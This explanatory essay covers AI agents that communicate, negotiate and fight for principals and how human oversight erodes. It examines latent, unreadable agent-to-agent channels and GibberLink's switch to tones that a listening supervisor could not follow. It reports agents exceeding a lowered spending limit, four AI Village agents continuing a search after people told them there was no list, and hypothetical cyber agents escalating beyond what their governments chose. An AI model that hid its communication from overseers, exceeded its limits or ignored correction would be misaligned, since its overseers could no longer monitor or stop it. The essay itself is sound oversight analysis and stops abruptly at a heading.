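# AI Agents That Communicate, Negotiate and Fight for People, and the Loss of Human Oversight

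## What does it mean for AI agents to act for people under human oversight?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps. It plans, acts through software or machines, observes the result and plans again. People and organisations use agents to answer customers, write code, buy goods, set prices, attack and defend computer networks, and help run military operations. Increasingly, those they deal with or act against use agents too. Human oversight is the ability of people to know what a system is doing, understand it, and change or stop it in time. There is a tension between using agents and overseeing them, because much of an agent's value comes from people not having to follow each step.

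### Agents and their principals

Most of the new agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text of its own. The model only produces output, so it needs other software to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes two layers of this software. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, while the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to services. Together they keep the cycle of planning, acting and observing going. According to the Gradient Institute's announcement, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, a chatbot answers and then waits for its user, whereas an agent checks what its last action did and changes its approach if something has gone wrong.

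Self-driving cars and chess engines run through the same cycle, so agents are not new. But older autonomous systems mostly followed known rules, which made them fairly predictable. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva point out in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input, by methods that are hard to observe. Nobody can work out what such an agent will do by reading its rules beforehand, so oversight has to happen largely while it runs.

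An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the other side in an exchange, which may be a person or another principal's agent. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Whether those agents share a principal matters a good deal.

Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company's chatbot to book a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference. The chatbot looks up the dates and venue, then passes the job to a booking agent in a plain-prose note that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent fills in the details that are usually right, those for an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

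Both agents work for the company, so its staff can read both sets of logs, find the bad guess and change either agent. If the booking agent belonged to a travel agency, the company would see only its own half of the exchange, even if the software were identical. The agency might not mind selling a more expensive seat, and the company could cancel the sale only if the agency cooperated or the contract allowed it.

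### Messages, bargains and fights

Agents with different principals can exchange messages, bargain or fight. A message can be a sentence, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that a second agent later opens. In bargaining, the principals' interests conflict, and the agents usually end by making a commitment. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, although Reid and colleagues note that humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Fighting covers attacking and defending computer networks and, in war, using weapons.

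The essay for SIPRI describes a hypothetical scenario in which two states could lose control of a fight between their cyber agents. The attacker's agent learns that more aggressive intrusions open more of the target network, and the defender's agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence. Each agent responds to the other by going further, and the fight escalates towards real-world damage that neither government chose. The essay adds that proper human oversight and rules for managing escalation could prevent this.

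Communicating, negotiating and fighting overlap. Agents bargain by exchanging messages, and a message with a hostile instruction hidden inside it is an attack. But each activity tends to strain oversight differently. The problem is often that people cannot follow the messages agents exchange, that a deal binds the principal before anyone has looked at it, or that a fight leaves people very little time to act.

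### Four conditions of oversight

A person can oversee an agent only if four conditions all hold. The person must receive information about what the agent is doing and understand it. They must also have time to act before the harm becomes permanent, and the power to stop or reverse the action.

Another invented example from Reid and colleagues shows why. A company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for a few days. Partway through, the manager in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. But the purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. The manager knew about the purchase, understood it and had time to correct it, but the correction never reached the agent. The company's practical remedy is now the marketplace's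 dispute process.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides oversight differently, into four requirements that are each necessary and together sufficient for it to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does. Epistemic access is knowledge, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) breaks down into knowledge of the system, its present state, the interventions open to the overseer and the effects of each. It therefore covers both information and understanding. Time is not listed separately. It could be counted as part of causal power, since a person who can only act too late has no power over the outcome, but it deserves separate treatment because AI agents act so fast.

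Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer, not the system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of an overseer who is being threatened. Poor working conditions may also reduce an overseer's motivation to look closely. AI agents themselves make it harder for overseers to have enough information, understanding, time and power, but a list of only those four conditions assumes that the overseer is willing and attentive. This is a real weakness, because people who face a steady stream of approval requests tend to over-trust the machine and approve by reflex.

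Each condition must be met more fully when the stakes are higher. An agent that arranges meetings needs far less watching than one that moves money or selects targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who design or regulate automated systems usually describe the overseer's position relative to a loop, the system's cycle of planning, acting and observing. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches and can stop the system. A human out of the loop has no role once the system starts. The positions differ in which of the four conditions they keep.

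| Position | Information | Understanding | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Arrives before each action | Needed for approval to mean anything | The system waits | Nothing happens without consent |
| On the loop | Arrives as the system acts | Has to keep pace with the system | Lasts only until the harm is permanent | Can halt the system, sometimes undo its work |
| Out of the loop | Arrives afterwards, if at all | Comes too late to change the outcome | None | None once the system has started |

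In principle, a human in the loop keeps all four, but the agent has to wait while the person reads each request. The position also guarantees less than it seems to, because someone who approves requests without understanding them is in the loop only formally. Moving the person onto the loop lets the agent run at its own pace, but the agent then proceeds unless the person objects, instead of waiting for approval.

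One agent can also work under several arrangements at once. A company might require approval for purchases above a certain sum, monitor mid-sized ones and let small ones through. Competition makes such limits hard to maintain. Reid and colleagues warn that fully automated arrangements may beat those with a human in the loop on speed and cost, even when handing over each decision looks reasonable on its own. The case for letting machines act at their own speed is strongest where delay itself causes harm, as it can when an attack is already spreading through a network.

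### The time condition

For a human on the loop, the condition about time comes down to one inequality:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < intervention window**

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the point when the harm can no longer be undone. If a person needs longer than that to notice the sign, decide what to do and act, they cannot intervene in time, even with good screens and a stop button.

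Industries with dangerous equipment have reasoned this way for decades. *Demonstrating the Feasibility And Reliability Of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2006 draft from the US nuclear regulator (NRC) about fires in power plants, defines available time in its glossary as the time from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences of not taking it. It compares this with the time needed for diagnosis, which includes the decision, and for implementation, which includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked. *Operator Response Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, sets a slightly stricter deadline. It measures available time from the alarm to the point when action is required to prevent the consequences, which excludes the time the remedy needs to work.

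The distinction between feasible and reliable actions in the nuclear work also applies to AI agents. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action fits into the available time, but the NRC counts it as reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. A single successful demonstration of an off switch is therefore weak evidence that people can reliably stop an agent.

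The other concerns the decision to leave the control room. Smoke that fills the room forces the operators out quickly. A fire elsewhere that slowly disables their instruments and controls doesn't force them to leave, and later NRC guidance warns that they may put off the decision until too little time remains for the work that follows it. Trouble with AI agents will often look more like the slow fire. It may appear as a few odd transactions, each with a plausible explanation.

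Faster machines shorten the time available for human review, and larger numbers of agents lengthen the time that review takes. As an invented example, suppose an organisation runs 200 agents and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 12,000 actions an hour. At 30 seconds a review, one person can check 120 actions an hour, so reviewing them all would take 100 people working without a pause, one for every two agents.

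With only 50 reviewers, the backlog grows by 6,000 actions an hour. An action that joins the queue after one hour waits an hour for review, and one that joins at the end of an eight-hour shift waits eight hours. If the agents need approval before acting, they slow to half their pace. If they carry on without it, the whole wait counts towards the time to notice, and the intervention window for many of those actions will have closed before anyone reviews them. The organisation could instead send one action in fifty to a person. Two people could review those 240 actions an hour, but oversight would then depend almost entirely on the rule that selects them.

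### Who governs the other agent

Once agents interact with other agents, how far an overseer can oversee them depends on who controls the rest of the system as well as on the overseer's own arrangements. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the minimum governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. As systems move up these levels, organisations have "progressively less control" over them, according to the summary of the study published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

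Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Examples include coding agents on a private codebase and an internal help desk. The organisation can inspect all the logs, change any agent's permissions and shut the whole system down, but it may not act promptly. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share one digital environment, an agent invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. A second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, while people told them repeatedly that there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it, although people had full power to stop it sooner.

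Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with common rules, as an online marketplace can do. Reid and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow one framework. But each organisation governs only its own agents. It cannot inspect a counterparty's agent, and it cannot see the other side's logs unless the rules provide for sharing, so it has less information and understanding of what happens. It also has less power to intervene, because once an agent has committed to a purchase or sent data to another organisation, its principal cannot undo that alone. The principal has to rely on cooperation, contract or the courts, which move at human or legal speed, and the counterparty may already have shipped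 the goods. Common rules can restore some of this oversight. For instance, a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final gives everyone more time to intervene.

In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. A principal may not know who is behind a counterparty, whether it is honest, or even whether it is an AI agent. No shared rules entitle the principal to the counterparty's records, and it may be unable to identify anyone to complain to. If agents start copying themselves or spreading a harmful instruction, nobody has the authority to shut them all down. The principal controls only its own agent. It can limit what the agent may do, treat every counterparty as untrustworthy, or withdraw. Voluntary standards for identity and reputation could provide some common ground, but the infrastructure for them is immature.

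Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a level through its own deployment decisions, not because its agents have become more capable. That is mostly right, but it doesn't fit well with one of their own cautions. A company may build a customer-service agent for human customers and believe that it governs the whole system. If a customer then sends an agent to talk for them, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern and has no sure way of detecting, because it cannot force anyone to declare an agent. A defender has even less choice when an intruder's agent enters its network, since it shares no rulebook with that agent's principal and may not know who the principal is.

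## How do AI agents send messages to each other, and can people read them?

Most agents that run on language models exchange ordinary text, because the models read and write text. An agent can leave a note for another agent in the same system, send a request to another company's agent over the internet, or post on a social network for agents, such as Moltbook. People can read these messages if they can get access to them. Researchers are also testing ways for agents to send each other the numbers their models compute internally, which people cannot read.

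### A request from one agent to another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents from different makers a common format for finding each other and handing over work. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose manager agent needs an urgent ingredient delivery.

The manager agent first has to find a supplier. A supplier's agent publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed place on its website that lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the login methods it accepts. There is no single global directory of cards, so the restaurant can use a public catalogue, keep its own list or enter a card's location by hand.

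The card can name the organisation behind the agent and carry a digital signature, which lets the restaurant check that nobody has altered the card. The signature is optional, and it doesn't prove that the supplier is honest or its agent competent. The supplier writes its own list of skills, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, compares the examples in such lists to product copy. The supplier's server, in turn, must reject anyone without the credentials it requires.

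The manager agent then sends a message with one or more parts, each containing text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. An order might combine a sentence ("We need 20 kilos of tomatoes by five; suggest a substitute if you have none") with labelled fields for the address and account number. The supplier's language model has to interpret the sentence, but an ordinary program can check the fields.

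The supplier's agent can answer immediately or open a task, which has its own number and a status such as "submitted", "working", "completed" or "failed". The restaurant's agent can check the status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or have the supplier's server notify it. The result, such as a confirmed order, comes back attached to the task.

A task can also pause because the supplier's agent needs more information or authorisation. A person could step in here, but the protocol doesn't require this. It labels every message from the requesting side as a "user" message, even if an agent wrote it, so the restaurant's agent may answer the question itself. The restaurant can ask to cancel a task, but A2A guarantees only that the supplier's side will try to do so. The task may already have finished or reached a stage at which the supplier doesn't support cancellation.

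### Agents, tools and the spread of both protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Jones and Blount's restaurant agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock records and A2A to deal with suppliers. A tool has a described input and output, and the software that runs the agent controls the connection. A remote agent, such as the supplier's, decides how to do the work and may call several tools of its own. A2A doesn't give the client access to that agent's memory, tools or plans, so the restaurant sees little beyond what the supplier's agent sends.

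Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a host for open software projects, two months later. The first stable version followed in March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, and that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 member organisations to more than 250 since December.

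More than 150 organisations support A2A, up from about 50 at its launch, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says that Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and that WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that people can start messages and calls through them. Both reports come from A2A's backers, and an organisation can support a protocol without sending much traffic over it.

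The evidence of heavy use is better for MCP. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users. But the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls to MCP tools through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August. Agents probably still spend far more time using tools than talking to other companies' agents.

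### Text as a record

When one agent acts on another's text, a person can later read the same words the receiving agent read, so the exchange also serves as an audit log. In the flight-booking example, staff could read the note between the two agents without special equipment or the cooperation of whoever built the model.

Under A2A, the agent that does the work decides which messages to store in a task's history, so the history may be incomplete. The agent may leave out temporary updates and any messages sent before the task began, and a client that loses its connection can miss updates. The specification recommends an audit trail for sensitive operations but doesn't require one. A principal who wants a full record has to keep their own.

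Even a complete log would record only what the agents sent, not how either one reached its decision. Agents can sometimes coordinate in ways reviewers miss, even when every message is readable.

### Passing numbers instead of words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's list based on the tokens before it, and the resulting list is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the final hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

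Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token so that the model can use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The model uses a token's key to calculate how relevant that token is to a later one, and the value is the information the later token receives. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

When agents exchange text, the sender runs the whole loop once per token, and the receiver must then convert the text back into its own hidden states and cache. In latent communication, the agents skip the text. The sender can send hidden states, which the receiver takes in as if they were the number lists for words. Or it can send its cache, and the receiver continues as if it had read the sender's text itself.

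Sending a model's internal states instead of text can save time and preserve detail. One token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for more than 40,000, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026). When the sender picks a word, it loses most of the information about the alternatives and its uncertainty between them. But these figures only measure capacity. A text can use more words, and Liu warns that a larger message may contain no more useful information.

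Latent messages are also bulky. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, that makes:

32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The cache for a message of 1,000 tokens would therefore take up about 131 megabytes, compared with roughly 4 kilobytes for the text. It would need about a second to cross a one-gigabit connection and a hundredth of a second on a 100-gigabit link inside a data centre. Liu puts the general condition for a gain in speed as follows:

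**time saved > set-up time + (message size ÷ bandwidth) + time to align the two models + time to insert the message**

A latent message contains thousands of numbers for each position, and a person who opens one has no way to look up what they mean. The receiving model may not be able to use them either, unless it is a copy of the sender or has been trained to use them.

### The Interlat experiments

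Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, tested whether two agents could work together without exchanging words. In their system, Interlat, one agent (the planner) makes a plan and another (the actor) carries it out. The planner's final hidden states, one for each token of the plan, pass through a small trained adapter into the actor. Most tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household where the actor has 20 steps to finish a chore. The models were small and open, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

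The actor tended to ignore the messages at first, so Du and colleagues trained it to respond differently to the right message than to one from another task, while staying close to what it would have done with the written plan. The table shows the share of chores the seven-billion-parameter actor completed, on kinds of task it had and hadn't seen in training.

| What the actor received | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
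|---|---|---|
| Full latent message | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Written plan, after training on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Latent message of eight steps, from a planner trained to compress | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Latent message from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The full latent message beat the written plan by about three points on seen tasks but by only half a point on unseen ones. The benefit disappeared when the actor was given messages from the wrong task, which is good evidence that it was using their content. On MATH, a set of competition problems, written plans scored higher overall (38.4% against 36.9%), although latent messages were slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

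Du and colleagues also report that compression made communication up to 24 times faster. The comparison is between two latent messages, a full-length one that took 9.19 seconds to produce and an eight-step one that took 0.39 seconds. Liu describes the speedup as a gain over natural language. The comparison didn't include text, but text would probably have taken about as long as the full-length message, since the planner generates that message token by token. The bigger problem is that on unseen tasks the actor did slightly worse with the short message than with no message at all, though the difference is within the margin of error.

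Messages could pass between model families. An actor built on Meta's Llama learned to use hidden states from Alibaba's Qwen and completed about 71% of chores. Without the adapter, however, the seven-billion-parameter actor wrote fluent text but finished only about 4% of its tasks.

### Still a research technique

Du and colleagues call Interlat a feasibility study, and the rest of the field is at a similar stage. Liu compares eighteen works and finds no general advantage for latent channels over text. Most of the methods assume that the sender and receiver run the same model, and the results are hard to compare because the studies use different models, hardware and definitions of delay. Liu lists real-world deployment as an open problem.

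A latent channel also requires access to the models' hidden states. A company that rents a closed model over the internet receives the model's text but cannot extract its hidden states, so two businesses whose agents use different closed models couldn't set up a latent channel today. The companies that run the models could, and outsiders might not notice.

Commercial AI services already reuse key-value caches when a model has to read the same long document again. This saves computation, and a person can still read the document. Liu distinguishes this reuse from latent messages, which may have no corresponding text.

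### Two stories about secret languages

Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook built chatbots that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. The bots first learned from several thousand negotiations between people, then practised against each other for points. Good English earned no points, so when both bots kept adapting to each other, their sentences decayed into repetitions such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one bot unchanged while the other learned. But news reports in 2017 claimed that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language.

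The bots' messages did drift away from readable English, but nobody shut the bots down in a panic, and nothing suggests that they were hiding anything or that their garbled English was an efficient code. Agents that learn only from results are not rewarded for writing readable messages, so developers who want readable messages have to build that into the training.

The second story began at a hackathon in early 2025. In a demonstration of GibberLink, two voice agents spoke in English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a code of modem-like sounds. Xie and Alanwar (2026) open *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* with this scene and call the switch reasonable, since people need slow speech and machines don't.

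The agents' developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, gave them the code, an existing open-source library called ggwave that turns text into tones, and told them to use it with other AIs. The messages were still in English, and anyone with the library could turn the tones back into words. The code wasn't much faster than talking. It transmits 8 to 16 bytes a second, and English spoken at 150 words a minute comes to about 15 letters and spaces a second. The developers mainly hoped to save the computing needed to produce and recognise speech.

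GibberLink showed how quickly a listener can lose track of a conversation. A supervisor listening to the call would have heard only bleeps once the agents switched from speech, and would have needed a recording and the right decoder to find out what they said after that.

### The case for machine formats and the case for words

Xie and Alanwar argue that two machines lose time if they use a code suited to humans, who communicate slowly. Speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, whatever the speaking rate, and they put all human behavioural output at about 10 bits a second.

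Language may also cause mistakes. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces many failures between cooperating agents to vague or misunderstood messages. The bad flight booking fits this description. If the booking agent had received the chatbot's internal state instead of a short note, it might have known that the traveller was not an executive leaving from head office. And when agents take thousands of actions an hour, people will never read most of their messages anyway.

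But the people overseeing agents also use their messages, and a record can be useful even if hardly anyone reads it. A company can search its messages after a loss, show them to a counterparty or a court, and have a second program screen them for trouble. Latent messages make all of this harder. Liu notes that corrupted or malicious numbers in a cache can affect an agent's later behaviour without leaving a readable trace. Xie and Alanwar themselves would keep language at a model's boundary, and they accept that giving it up inside the model makes the model harder to audit.

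Latent messages currently offer little between companies, because the models differ, the connections are slower and neither side has much reason to trust an unreadable file from the other. The savings are largest inside one organisation that runs many copies of one model on fast hardware. Liu therefore recommends text for exchanges between organisations and wherever people need to review the messages. Latent communication would suit messages between closely linked agents about intermediate steps, which the user doesn't need to see.

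This division is sensible, but people may still need to see the intermediate steps. The flight-booking note was an intermediate step between two agents in the same company, and the staff needed it when the booking went wrong.

### Could translation give people both?

A translation tool would let agents use their own format and still let people read the messages in words on request. This works perfectly for coded text. A decoder recovers every letter of a GibberLink call, and a simple program can display structured data as a form. Allowing such formats only with a public decoder and a stored copy of the messages would add very little work.

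Hidden states have no such decoder. A tool could produce a plausible sentence for a latent message, but someone would still have to check that it covered everything the receiving agent used. One test is to give the receiver the translation instead of the original and see whether it behaves the same way. Interlat allows a rough version of this test, because every full-length message has a matching written plan. When Du and colleagues gave the seven-billion-parameter actor that plan in place of the latent message, its success on seen tasks fell from 70.5% to 64.3%. Part of the drop may come from the actor's training, which had prepared it for latent messages. Part may come from information missing from the plan, which a reviewer who read only the plan would also have missed. The compressed messages have no matching written plan to compare.

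Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a program can separate the "thoughts" behind two agents' hidden states and identify which ones the agents share. In their example, one agent chooses a car to the airport for speed and luggage space, another chooses a train for speed and punctuality, and the method isolates the factor they have in common. The method doesn't name the factors, so a person would still have to work out that a certain number stands for speed.

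As a compromise, Liu prefers a hybrid message that combines a short readable statement with a latent payload. A cryptographic seal can tie the two together so nobody can swap the payload afterwards. Liu cites an experiment in which checks on the text alone missed tampering with a cache, while integrity checks on the payload caught it. The seal can't show that the statement describes the payload truthfully, and a sender with valid credentials can still attach a harmful payload.

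Even an imperfect translator would be useful. An organisation could keep most of the gain in speed by storing latent messages and translating only a sample, or those that came before an accident. Full caches would take up a lot of storage, but short messages would not, since one of Interlat's eight-step messages would fit in about 60 kilobytes. The organisation would also have to keep the matching versions of the models, because the numbers in the messages mean little without them.

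Until someone can verify translations, it is safer to let only the readable part of a message have consequences outside the system. A marketplace could rule, for example, that an agent's price and delivery date bind its principal only if they appear in the text. The agents could still use latent messages to work out an offer, but both principals could read what they had agreed to.

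## What happened when thousands of agents were left to talk among themselves?

Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. Researchers have since collected millions of the posts and found little conversation in them. People were behind an unknown but substantial part of the writing.

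### How agents joined and posted

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays on in the background of its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs a file of instructions from the site, the agent registers with a single request, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

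The file instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads the latest steps from Moltbook's server and follows them. It reads the feed and may comment or post. Owners add their own files, which, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

Every agent therefore follows instructions from both its owner and the site, and the site's instructions had a strong effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of these instructions and found six changes in 40 days. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist at the start of March halved the number of daily posts.

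### A fast start and a long tail

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered in the first 72 hours. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments that about 175,000 agents wrote in the first 61 days. The agents wrote half of those comments in the first nine days.

Meta bought the site in March 2026 and it is still running, but has gained few new participants. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 183,565 active accounts up to the end of July, only about 8,500 more than Ayan had found four months earlier.

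Ayan found that 62.8% of the early posts were commands to create or claim cryptocurrency tokens rather than messages addressed to anyone. A typical command was a line of code that an outside program reads before crediting the account. On 9 February, the busiest day for posts, 96% of posts were such commands. Among the other 815,779 early posts, about 29% concerned AI agents and their tools, 11% cryptocurrency and finance, 9% Moltbook itself, and 7% consciousness, identity and memory, the subjects that made the site famous.

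### Eighty-eight accounts for every owner

In its first week Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a cloud security company, revealed that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners:

**1,500,000 accounts ÷ 17,000 owners ≈ 88 accounts per owner**

Anyone could use a script to register unlimited accounts, so a reader who saw fifty agents agree could not tell whether they had fifty owners or one.

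The accounts probably contributed very unevenly to the average, and most did nothing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that only 20,894 agents had posted by 2 February, about 1.4% of the advertised number. By June the site listed 2.9 million agents, of which people had verified about 207,000. The other 93% had no confirmed owner to whom someone could complain. Even for a verified agent, the records show who claimed the account, which isn't always the person who wrote the post.

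### The exposed database

On 31 January, researchers at Wiz were browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors when they found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such keys are normally harmless because the database limits what a visitor can do with them. Moltbook, whose founder had said that AI wrote all of its code, had not set those limits. The key gave access to about 4.75 million records, including the login keys of every registered agent, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Moltbook stored the conversations unencrypted, and in some of them agents had shared keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts.

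Anyone with an agent's login key could post under its name. Visitors could also rewrite existing posts, and Wiz edited one to prove it. Moltbook fixed the last of these security flaws about three hours after Wiz's first message. The site then went offline for roughly 44 hours and reset every agent's key. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else tampered with posts, but the name on a post published before the fix is weak evidence of who wrote it.

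### How much of it was conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6% of the threads with any comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The first comment typically arrived within a minute.

They also measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run both ways, meaning that each agent has commented on at least one of the other's posts. Reciprocity was 3.3%, compared with 30–60% in studies of human online communities. Ayan reports 2.7% and Li 1.1%, although Ayan also cites an estimate of 19.7% for the first three and a half days.

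All of these collections lack some comments, and nested replies were especially hard to retrieve from the site. This makes threads look flatter and exchanges more one-sided than they were. But Di Ciocco and colleagues also found mostly one-way exchanges on Moltbook. They compared it with six months of Reddit from 2008, when Reddit was also new to user-made communities, and found more back-and-forth among the people there.

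Researchers disagree about whether the comments addressed the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the comments generic because they shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the post above. This is a poor test, since a short comment can answer a long post in different words. Ayan instead used a model to score how similar comments and posts were in meaning. Comments scored 0.182 with their own post and 0.117 with a random one. So the agents were responding to what they read at least some of the time, though the gap is small.

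The agents' posts were often repetitive. In *Behind the Prompt* (2026), 32.9% of 370,737 posts from the first 12 days had the same title and text as another post. Token commands probably explain many of these, but the agents' other writing also varied little. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) scored how much an agent's posts and comments differed from each other within a week. Identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents 0.49. The agents' scores also fell over their first four weeks, while those of Reddit users did not.

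De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, compare the agents more favourably with human communities. Across more than 4 million posts, they found many of the same statistical patterns. For instance, a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time. These patterns describe how attention is distributed, though, and can appear even where hardly anyone holds a conversation.

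### How much of it was human

An owner could influence a post by typing it and sending it under the agent's name, asking the agent to write about a certain subject, or leaving standing instructions that made the subject likely. All three produced the same kind of public post.

Li tried to separate them by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts it at odd moments. Li therefore calculated a score for each account:

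**irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap**

Li classes accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous range, 54.8% were in the human-influenced range, and the rest were in between.

These percentages do not reliably measure human involvement. Suppose an agent posts every hour until its owner's laptop shuts down overnight, leaving gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours between posts. Its score is about 1.3, so Li's method would label it human-influenced although nobody prompted it. *Autoreflection* (2026) makes this objection. It accepts very regular timing as a sign of automation, but does not accept irregular timing as proof of a human author. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest long-running accounts, many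 of which acted more than once a minute and were plainly automated.

Li mainly used the shutdown to check the method. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, and Li takes this as evidence that people came back first. But Li also writes that automatic agents resumed before their owners did, to explain why the share of regular accounts then rose to 47.9%. These claims contradict each other, and the reset had locked out every agent until a person logged it in again.

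Li also traced the origins of six viral themes. The first posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism", the agents' lobster-themed religion, came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range. The other two themes were talk of secret languages and the phrase "my human", which appeared in Moltbook's own instructions. Li could not classify the accounts that started these two from the timing data. Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only 15.3% of the accounts Li could classify were clearly autonomous, so four picked at random would have about an even chance (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51) of including no such agent.

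There is better evidence that people were involved. Li reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Wiz showed that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, and a reporter for Wired posted there by copying the commands that agents use. Li also found four accounts that left 131,399 comments, nearly all on one day and often seconds apart on the same post, which suggests that one operator ran them with a script. These accounts made up 32% of the comments in Li's early sample, but their share of the whole site was probably much smaller, because Ayan counted 4.4 million comments for that day.

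Owners could steer their agents without writing any posts themselves. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners, of whom 50 had changed their agent's set-up and 35 did so at least weekly. One owner they interviewed noticed that his agent, which wrote about the cost of food, kept responding to the same things, so he widened its brief to finance. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, so other owners may have interfered less.

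So what looked like a society of machines was partly human, and some of its most famous moments were staged. Nobody has reliably measured how much of it was human. In February Moltbook added a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people, but a person can have a model solve it and then post whatever they like.

### Agents under known instructions

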